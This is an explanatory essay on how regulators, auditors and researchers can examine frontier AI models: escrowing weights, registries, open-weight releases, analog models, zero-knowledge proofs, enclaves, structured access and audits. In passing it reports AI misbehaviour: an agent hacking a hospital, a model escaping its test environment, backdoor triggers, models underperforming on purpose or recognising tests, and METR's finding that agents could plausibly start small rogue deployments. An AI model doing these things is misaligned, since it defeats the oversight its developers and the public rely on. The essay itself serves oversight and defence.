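In 1986, finding the exact sequences of Enzo's DNA would have taken a great deal of work. Today, sequencing the longest of the three pieces, about 1,300 letters, is routine. A scientist could now learn much more from the sample than in 1986, even though the text of the patent is no more informative than it was.

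Methods for studying AI models are improving, but some of them need the model itself. Nobody could apply the classifier that detected the insecure-code trigger, or Anthropic's tool for putting activations into words, to a system card or to a saved conversation with a model that no longer exists.

Investigators would also need to run the model to find out why something happened. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in March, and the developer replaces the model in June. In September, investigators want to know whether the agent would have stopped if its instructions had stated clearly that the hospital was real. The logs record what the agent did once, under one set of instructions. If investigators had the old model, they could run the scenario a thousand times with the clearer instructions and a thousand times with the original ones, and compare the results.

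Developers can preserve weights themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to do so for all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is cheaper than using a custodian and avoids making another copy that someone could steal. But the promise ends with the company, and a developer facing a lawsuit may have reason to get rid of an embarrassing model. A published cryptographic commitment would reveal whether a developer had swapped one file for another, but it could not restore a deleted file. The same issue came up in Lundak's case, where, as the Federal Circuit recounted, the patent office's appeal board had refused to treat university laboratories as proper depositories because they could not guarantee that the cells would remain available.

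### How source-code escrow works

Escrow is closer to what is needed than a patent deposit. In escrow, a third party keeps something sealed and releases it only if an agreed event occurs. Patent deposits are a poor fit because they exist so that other people can get samples.

Software customers have used escrow for decades. A hospital that buys a records system usually gets a program that its staff can run but cannot easily repair, because the supplier keeps the source code, the version that programmers can read and edit. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the hospital may be stuck with software that nobody can fix. To guard against this, the hospital and the supplier sign a contract with an escrow agent. The supplier deposits the source code with the agent and updates the deposit with each new release. If the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the program, the agent gives the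 code to the hospital, which can normally use it only to keep its own system running.

In a typical contract, a customer who wants the code released tells the agent that a release condition has occurred, and the agent notifies the supplier. The supplier then has a fixed period, often a week or two, to object. If it objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or a court decides. This protects the supplier against false claims, but a customer with a broken system may have to wait.

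The customer also needs to know that the deposit is usable, or it could discover in an emergency that files are missing. The simplest check is to confirm that the expected files are there and open correctly. A better one is to build a working program from the deposited code on a clean machine, using only the supplier's instructions. The most thorough is to compare that program with the one the customer uses.

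### What escrow for weights would have to settle

Escrow for a frontier model would instead mainly benefit accident investigators, regulators and courts, who would need to be able to run the model but might never need their own copy. A few business customers might also want it so that they could keep using a model after its developer failed.

The agreement would have to list which files the developer must deposit. The weights are useless without the configuration, which specifies how the parts of the network fit together, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model processes. To reconstruct an incident, investigators would also want the standing instructions, filters and tools that were in use at the time. The agreement would also have to specify which versions the developer must deposit, because covering only released models would leave out unreleased ones like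 Anthropic's Model 2.

File size is not a serious obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a common format, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model ten times as large would take up 3.5 terabytes.

Running the model in the distant future would be harder. The model needs inference software, the code that loads the weights and computes the outputs, and that software is written for particular chips. Reproducing its outputs exactly also requires the same type of chip, and an investigator in 2040 may not be able to find working chips from 2026. The custodian could keep some old machines working, or it could adapt the model to newer chips while the old ones still worked and record how much the outputs changed.

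The custodian might be a commercial escrow agent, a national laboratory or a regulator. The Budapest Treaty's regulations allow both public and private bodies to hold deposits. A custodian of weights would need much tighter security than a culture collection, and ideally would have no stake in any AI developer. It would also need a successor in case it closed, for which the treaty's rule on transferring cultures is a good starting point.

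To reduce the risk of theft or misuse, the developer could encrypt the files and split the key among three organisations, so that opening the deposit would take any two of them. But nobody can run an encrypted model to check that it works. A reasonable compromise would be to test the model fully before encrypting it, then have the custodian regularly check that the encrypted file has not changed, which does not require the key.

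The initial test should be stricter than the one for microbes, because a file that loads and produces fluent text may still be the wrong model, just as a living culture may be the wrong one. The tester could run several thousand fixed prompts through both the deposited model and the public service, with the filters off and the same settings, and compare the log-probabilities. Rounding would cause small differences, but a different model would normally produce much larger ones. The developer could change the public service later, so the tester would have to repeat the test from time to time.

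Triggers are likely to cause the most argument. A court can establish fairly easily whether a company is insolvent, but people will disagree about whether an AI incident is serious enough to justify opening a deposit. The agreement would have to say who decides, on what evidence, and whether the developer's objection puts the release on hold. A two-week delay might be acceptable when investigators are studying a past accident, but not when other copies of the same model are still causing harm. The agreement would also need to define "release", because letting investigators run the model on the custodian's machines is much less risky than sending them the weights.

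Finally, the parties would need to agree when to delete the model. The Budapest regulations set a minimum storage period but no maximum. Weights may need a maximum, because models can memorise personal information from their training data, and an obsolete model can still be dangerous. One option is to keep each model for a fixed number of years after its last use, and longer if an investigation is still open. The custodian would then have to delete the model and every backup, and an outside auditor would have to confirm the deletion.

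### Model registries

A government that thinks storing models is too risky or expensive can keep a record of them instead. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country create a central database of frontier models, and that developers register a model before releasing it. It notes that governments already have similar registries for medical devices, chemicals and products that contain nuclear material.

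A developer would report the model's size, the computing power used to train it, and the amount, type and source of the training data. It would also outline the model's architecture, functions and security, give test results, and explain how it monitors the model after release. It would confirm or update its entry on the register twice a year. Developers that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered, so a developer that failed to register would also lose customers.

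Under the proposal, developers would mostly report information they already had, and would not need a licence or have to meet new safety standards. McKernon and colleagues argue that safety testing was not mature enough in 2024 for governments to set such standards with confidence, and that a registry would help officials learn what rules they needed. They also want the registry to be confidential where necessary, since details of training methods could help competitors or people who want to build a dangerous model.

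According to McKernon and colleagues, China already required developers of certain algorithms to file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of release. The EU's AI Act required registration of AI systems in high-risk uses such as education and law enforcement, but mainly to collect contact details.

A registry is much easier to set up than escrow, and a thief who broke into it might find trade secrets but would not get a working model. But officials would depend on developers to report accurately, as they usually do with written disclosure. After an incident, investigators could use a registry to find out who made a model, how large it was and which tests it had passed, but not how it would have behaved under different instructions.

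A country could combine a registry with deposit at a custodian. Each registry entry could list the sealed copy's location, the date the custodian will delete it, and the cryptographic commitment that identifies its files. The regulator would then know which models would be available to examine after an incident, without storing any weights itself.

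## The case for releasing something others can run or check

With a registry or a sealed deposit, outsiders still need somebody's permission to examine a model. A developer can remove that need by releasing something that anyone can run or check. The options, from most to least revealing, are the model itself, a smaller model built in the same way, and a mathematical proof about a model that stays secret.

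Supporters of this approach want AI developers to work more like scientists, who trust a result more once others have repeated it, including people the original team did not choose. Readers of a system card can't repeat the results it reports.

### Releasing the weights

Several companies, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), publish the weights of their models for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls these open-weight models and uses "open source" only for releases that also include the training data and code.

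Anyone who has the weights can repeat the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking. A sceptic can run the same prompts, then reword them, translate them into Welsh, or fine-tune the model for an hour and see whether the refusals survive. The sceptic can also read the model's activations, and can publish the results without the developer's consent. Nobody needs a custodian, because many people keep copies. (The same freedom lets people strip out a model's safeguards.)

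The largest models are hard for outsiders to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At two bytes per weight, they would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing them to half a byte per weight would cut that to 18 chips but change the model slightly. A download also leaves out the filters and standing instructions in the developer's own service, so the downloaded model may behave differently from the one in the service.

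Weights do not show how the developer made them. They are the result of a huge number of small adjustments, and nobody can trace each one back to the text that caused it, just as nobody can tell from a total of 1,000 which numbers were added. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for a data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included it.

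Some developers release everything. A Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model, and Lambert lists other fully released models, such as OLMo and Pythia. NVIDIA has released much, but not all, of the data used to train its Nemotron models.

Outsiders who have the training data can check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. They can also look for the documents that caused a strange behaviour, train a small model without them, and see whether the behaviour disappears. If the developer fixed the order of every sum, as Donaghy and colleagues did, outsiders can also replay individual training steps. But the fully open models are much smaller than frontier models, and few outsiders could afford to repeat a full frontier training run.

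### How close open models are to closed ones

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

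These figures depend on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a much longer gap in cybersecurity, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another general index at its launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

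Because the gap is small, researchers can study a model about as capable as the closed models of a few months ago. But they learn little about any particular closed model that way. Moonshot and Anthropic train their models differently, and Chang and colleagues found that even small models trained on the same data can fail on different safety prompts.

Publishing weights also does not guarantee that anyone examines a model before the public uses it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy objects that these models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones, citing Kimi K3, which escaped its test environment. The objection seems right, since letting everyone test a model doesn't make anyone responsible for testing it.

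### Releasing a smaller model built the same way

Companies that sell access to closed models are unlikely to publish the weights. As a compromise, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" model of the same type, trained on the same data with the same objectives. The company would then train the analog further to imitate the frontier model's outputs. Outsiders could look for faults in the analog and develop safeguards for it, and the company could apply what they learned to the frontier model.

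The stand-in would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's weights, a range wide enough to hide the frontier model's exact size. The company would publish it one to three months after the frontier model, with a general description of the data and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Before publishing, the company would have to check that the stand-in did not make misuse easier. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year. After that, regulators could fine companies that did not comply or suspend their future releases.

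Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that a stand-in with eight billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Most of this, $70,053, would pay for the initial training.

That estimate looks too low. If two models have the same design and training data, the computing power needed to train them grows roughly in proportion to their size, so a stand-in with 0.5% to 5% of the weights should need about the same percentage of the computing power. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this rule but expect savings because the two models would share data preparation and other infrastructure. Sharing those would not reduce the chip time, which makes up nearly all of their estimate. Frontier models are also now larger than the example assumes, and a stand-in for Kimi K3 would have between 14 and 140 billion weights. A company that can afford the frontier model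 could still afford the stand-in, but the cost would no longer be trivial.

### Whether findings carry over to the large model

The proposal depends on findings from small models also holding for large ones. One of its main pieces of evidence is an experiment on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, led by Narmeen Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal. In a model with half a billion weights, the team found a steering vector, a list of numbers that suppresses the behaviour when added to the model's activations. They then translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and three billion weights. The trigger had worked almost every time in these larger models, but it worked less than 5% of the time once the translated vector was added.

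In a second study, Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors from Llama models with one or three billion weights to one with eight billion. The vectors worked about as well as those made for the larger model. Upadhyay and colleagues also point out that after Meta released Llama in 2023, more than 60 peer-reviewed studies used versions of it to develop safety or interpretability tools. Several of these tools later worked on closed frontier models.

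This is good evidence that stand-ins would help people build tools, but weaker evidence that a stand-in would reveal what is wrong with a frontier model. In the two experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its stand-in. The researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted to change, and they needed access to the larger model's internals to translate the vectors. An outsider with only the stand-in could not check whether a fix worked on the frontier model.

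The hardest cases are abilities and behaviours that appear only in the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that a stand-in might not show these, although they argue that abilities mostly grow smoothly with size. But small, smooth improvements in accuracy on each step of a task can suddenly change whether a model can finish it. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts. The success rate rises to about 37% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to about 90% at 99.9%.

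If the task is breaking into a computer network, a stand-in at the 95% level would almost never get in, so testers would have no chance to learn whether the frontier model, at 99.9%, covers its tracks afterwards. The same may apply to recognising tests, since a stand-in too weak to notice a test would give no warning that the frontier model behaves differently when it notices one.

Companies could make the scheme more informative by releasing stand-ins in three or four sizes. Outsiders could then look for a trend across the sizes and publish predictions about the frontier model, which someone with access to it could test. Upadhyay and colleagues list studies of this kind as future work. For now, a fault in a stand-in would be a good reason to look for the same fault in the frontier model, but finding no fault would be only weak evidence that the frontier model has none.

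Outsiders would also have to trust the company's account of how it made the stand-in, and a company could quietly leave out the data that caused an embarrassing behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest audits by national AI safety institutes. Cryptographers are developing ways to prove facts about how a company trained a model, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026), one such system, reports results only for models with up to 13 billion weights. Proofs about running a finished model are much more advanced.

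### How a developer could prove a test score

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) described how a developer could prove a model's accuracy while keeping its weights hidden. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into certificates showing that a fixed, private model achieved a stated score on a set of test questions.

Suppose a developer wants to prove to a regulator that its secret model gets at least 90% on a 500-question multiple-choice test about recognising dangerous requests. They could proceed as follows:

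1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one exact set of weights.
2. The regulator sends the questions, along with rules for how the model must choose its answers. It waits until after the first step so that the developer cannot adjust the weights to suit the test.
3. The developer runs the model on each question and records the answer.
4. For each answer, the developer's software produces a proof that the committed weights lead from that question to that answer.
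5. The regulator's software checks each proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, and the regulator counts how many answers are right.

The regulator never sees the weights, but if the developer used another model or made up an answer, the check would fail, except with a probability too small to matter.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer C, the regulator can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million. If C is wrong, and the regulator picks each number in r from a billion possibilities, the chance that the two results match is at most one in a billion.

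This simple check requires the regulator to see the grids. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead commits to the weights and to the intermediate values of the calculation, and the regulator checks only random combinations of them. The developer also mixes in random numbers that hide the values without affecting the checks. The regulator learns that the calculation is correct and nothing more about the weights. Software derives the checks from the commitments, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones.

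### What proofs cost in late 2026

Until recently, cryptographic proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November, presents a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) a second. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a 1,024-token request is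 about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Producing a proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That is too much for every reply of a popular service, but it is practical for a test. If each of the regulator's 500 questions took up 1,024 tokens, the developer could produce all the proofs in about 80 minutes on one chip, and the regulator could check them in under two and a half hours.

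However, the test would have to be simple. Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* presents a rival system, points out that FlashProve works on 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only the next token. That is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but not for a long written answer or an agent that works for hours. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

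FlashProve also works with a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes the usual arithmetic hard to prove. According to Solberg, the copy's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The two could therefore score differently on the same test.

Solberg's own system proves whole replies, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, proving a 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. The system is better suited to open-weight models, for customers who want to know whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises.

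Other systems save time by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, but does not claim to hide the weights or to authenticate a whole run from a small sample. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes sampling the calculation that a commercial service actually performs, so that no whole-number copy is needed. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. The largest model Song has run through the full system has about four billion weights.

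Of these systems, FlashProve has handled by far the largest model, though Kimi K3 is seven times larger than that model. A report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

The software also has to do what the mathematics requires. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's main guarantees, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. An error in the checking program could cause it to accept a false claim, and an error in the proving program could leak the weights.

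*ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes a way for banks to prove to supervisors that a lending model meets agreed fairness limits. The design calls for a separate commitment to the model's weights, but the current software lacks one. A supervisor can therefore confirm that some set of weights produced the result, but cannot check whether they match weights the bank discloses separately.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can provide similar evidence at a much lower cost. It is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The developer loads the weights, the regulator loads the test, and the processor runs the test on the model. The processor then uses a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip to sign a statement identifying the software and files it used. The regulator can check the signature with the matching public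 key.

Song cites measurements in which an H100 chip lost 2.9% of its speed when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% when handling one. An enclave can run the original model instead of a whole-number copy, and can run long tests as well as short ones. It can also keep the test questions secret from the developer, who has to see them to produce a zero-knowledge proof.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. An attacker who extracted a signing key could sign false statements, and one who found a flaw in the chip's internal software might be able to do the same. Song notes that this method also requires particular chips and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

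Trusting a chipmaker instead of paying for cryptographic proofs is probably reasonable for a regulator and a developer in the same country. Two rival governments checking each other's models might not both trust an American chipmaker, so they would have more reason to pay for the proofs.

### What a proven score leaves open

Both methods can show that a particular file gave certain answers to certain questions, but not that the questions were any good. A developer could prove a score of 95% on a test that was too easy, or on one whose answers the model had seen in training. It could also prove a reassuringly low score on a test of hacking ability when better instructions to the model would have produced a high one.

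So far, invented scores have not been the main problem with safety documents. For instance, METR's objections to Anthropic's risk report concerned a survey and gaps in the argument, and proofs of the test results would not have resolved those objections.

A proven test score also does not show that the public gets the same model. The developer would have to prove separately that its live replies come from the model that was tested. Proving this for every reply would take too much computation, but a random sample might be enough. If the developer secretly sent 1% of requests to a different model, a regulator who checked 300 random replies would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one reply from that model, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. The developer would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

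Even this would work only if the service ran the version of the model the proofs covered. Song points out that commercial services do not run the whole-number copy, so an honest provider would sometimes be unable to prove that its reply was genuine. The commitment would also have to include the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model. Proofs about a public service would not cover models the company used only internally.

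Finally, the parties have to agree on each test in advance. Suppose the regulator notices that the model's answer to question 212 changes when the question names a company. To find out why, the regulator might want to try a hundred variations, read the activations and fine-tune the model, but the proofs it already holds would not help with any of that.

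## The case for controlled access and inspection

A regulator who wants to know why a model changed its answer to a particular question needs to experiment with the model. Under an arrangement usually called structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets approved outsiders work with the model through an online interface or at its offices. The developer doesn't have to publish the weights or send them to a custodian.

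Supporters of controlled access and inspection think it would give reviewers most of the benefit of holding the weights, with much less risk of theft. Reviewers can follow up a surprising result, the developer can end access at any time, and several companies already offer such access. Inspectors who visit the company can also examine its security and learn what its staff are worried about, which they couldn't do from the weights alone.

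### Using a model without holding it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information and a tool. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it, inspect it and pass it on. But people can also use the model to write an essay or sort messages without seeing the file. Structured access gives users the tool but not enough information to make their own altered version.

The alternative is to publish some of the information and hold back the rest, which Shevlane thinks works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would write offensive things, so they published the model without the code that makes it produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Developers also can't take back what they have published. If they run the model on their own servers instead, they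 can watch how people use it, block a user, or switch off an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

Shevlane wrote mainly about customers, such as businesses then building products on GPT-3, but thought controlled access could also serve researchers. A developer could fine-tune a model at a researcher's request after vetting the change. A researcher could also send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results.

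One objection to controlled access is that it gives developers a lot of power. Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules and require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, or that an independent body could host many companies' models and decide who may use them. Shevlane added that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. The point about publishing is fair, but both proposals depend on somebody other than the developer setting the rules, and so far developers have mostly set their own.

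### What outside researchers need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined how researchers were getting access to models. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied models their own organisation had built, and in 22 they studied openly released ones. Only six relied entirely on a developer's interface, and none of these was about interpretability.

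Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Some wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had, and the open models of the time were too weak. That is less of a problem now that the best open-weight models are only a few months behind, though they are still no substitute for a particular closed model.

Eight interviewees complained that developers told them too little about the models they were studying. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to fine-tuning on human feedback, then learned that the model had never been trained that way.

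Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API", an interface through which researchers' programs can send requests to models. Researchers could see log-probabilities, fine-tune models, change how each word is picked, and use related models of different sizes. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. Developers would also disclose which model a researcher was using and how it was trained. The most sensitive features would go only to trusted researchers who needed them.

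Researchers needed very different levels of access. Those who measured what models can do could mostly work by sending large numbers of prompts. Interpretability researchers wanted far more access, and one said "you'd need everything".

### Fine-tuning and activations at a distance

An interface can give researchers quite deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. The researcher uploads 500 dangerous requests, each with a helpful answer. The developer checks the file, copies the model on its own servers, trains the copy on the examples and gives it a name. The researcher uses that name to send prompts to the copy and counts the refusals in its replies. When the project ends, the developer deletes the copy.

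Companies already sell a version of this to ordinary customers. Microsoft's cloud service, for instance, has let them fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. A commercial service would normally reject the 500 dangerous examples, so the researcher would need special permission, but the technical setup is much the same.

Activations are harder because there are so many of them and they reveal more about the model's design. One solution is to let the researcher's program see them without letting the researcher see them. Here is how that might work for a researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises tests:

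1. The researcher collects 1,000 prompts from safety tests and 1,000 ordinary requests.
2. The researcher writes a program that runs the model on each prompt and records the activations at one stage of the calculation.
3. The program uses half of the recordings to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
4. The program tries the probe on the other half and reports how often it is right.
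5. The developer runs the program on its own servers and sends back that one figure.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, though the researcher would still have to rule out trivial explanations, such as the test prompts being longer. The researcher can also see how the model's answers change when the program sets some activations to zero, without knowing what those activations were.

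The developer has to keep the program from leaking the weights, most simply by limiting how much it can send back. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, so a program that could return one kilobyte per run would need 350 million runs to copy them.

This arrangement is slow for exploratory work, because the researcher has to submit a new program for each idea. Writing the program also requires some knowledge of how the model is laid out. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has proposed letting researchers write and debug their code on a mock-up before the developer runs it on the real system. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map some of a model's workings without seeing the numbers, but another warned that any useful interface would reveal a good deal about the design, such as the number and size of the model's parts.

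Developers may build such interfaces for their own reasons. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* argued that AI companies will increasingly want to protect their models from their own employees, and so will need a secure way for staff to fine-tune them. Opening it to a smaller number of outsiders would then add little cost or risk.

### Three kinds of access and three levels

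The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it, which people tend to lump together, and then combine the three into access levels AL1 to AL3.

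| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and the option to turn filters off | Standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding log-probabilities, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Tool settings, a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
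| AL3 | White-box, adding all activations, the power to change them, freer forms of fine-tuning, and the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, since an evaluator can do it without seeing the weights.

The levels differ in what an evaluator can do if, for example, a new model fails all 50 times it is asked to break into a practice computer network. With AL1 access, the evaluator can read the model's reasoning to find out whether it refused, got stuck or gave up. If it refused, the evaluator can repeat the test on a version without safety training.

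With AL2 access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on a few hundred successful break-ins and see whether it starts to succeed. Log-probabilities would show how close the model came to succeeding. If it gives the right command a 1% chance at the crucial step, the log-probability shows this directly, while 50 attempts have about a 60% chance of never producing the command, because 0.99^50 is about 0.6.

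With AL3 access, the evaluator can check the activations for signs that the model is failing on purpose. The evaluator can also read the developer's transcripts to see whether and how its staff got the model to succeed.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think companies could offer AL2 now because it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and existing safeguards such as confidentiality agreements could probably handle any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

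Outside evaluators often had too little time. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, since log-probabilities give precise results from fewer runs. Extra documents help less, because evaluators lack the time to read them.

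The scheme is useful mainly as a shared vocabulary. An evaluator who writes "we had AL2 access for five days" tells readers much more than one who writes "we tested the model before release". But Charnock and colleagues link the levels to the EU code through their own reading of it, and they don't say exactly when a model is risky enough to need a higher level.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

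A reviewer with full access to a model can still miss important problems in how it is deployed. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its contractor platforms without its filters against biological weapons, and testing the model would not have revealed that.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company. Auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally, because these can cause harm without being released to the public.

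Auditors would need to examine the model, its training processes, how the company divides its computing power among projects, and records of how it makes decisions. They would also need to interview staff. If a company claimed, for example, that only 40 employees could copy the weights, an auditor could read the access logs, try to reach the weights from an ordinary staff account, and ask engineers whether there were any exceptions.

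Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. These are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about one system. For example, they might conclude that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's work, provided the developer's account of its monitoring is accurate.

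At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust, so they can say more about risks across the company. At AAL-3, they take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. This standard is so demanding that auditors might have to account for all of the company's large computers to rule out a secret model, for example.

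AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached by the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. One of their first examples of an AAL-1 audit is METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR has been more modest about its role. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

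Each audit finding would also list the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and the filters in use, and would lapse if those changed. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as safety culture from time to time, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor public services for changes.

Most auditors would be private organisations overseen by a public body, as in financial auditing. But financial auditors failed to prevent huge frauds at companies such as Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues partly blame such failures on auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their income. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so AI auditors could easily become just as dependent.

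### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious review so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for supporters, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how each company used them.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

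It would have been very hard to reach those conclusions from outside. METR tested the agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR itself. Companies privately told METR about incidents of their agents misbehaving. They also described how they monitored their agents and gave some details of how the models were built. From those details, METR concluded that the most capable models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them out, so monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work.

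Some of this evidence still depended on trusting the companies. A model's written reasoning is a better guide to what the model is doing if the developer has not trained that reasoning to look legible, and METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately done so. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, METR had gone well beyond reviewing one company's report, but it could not have ruled out that the companies were deceiving it.

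The four companies agreed to this in advance. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, reports that METR also prepared a private report for each company. METR reviewed all four companies over the same period, without waiting for a product launch. It thinks companies should have such reviews regularly, which would also cover models they never release.

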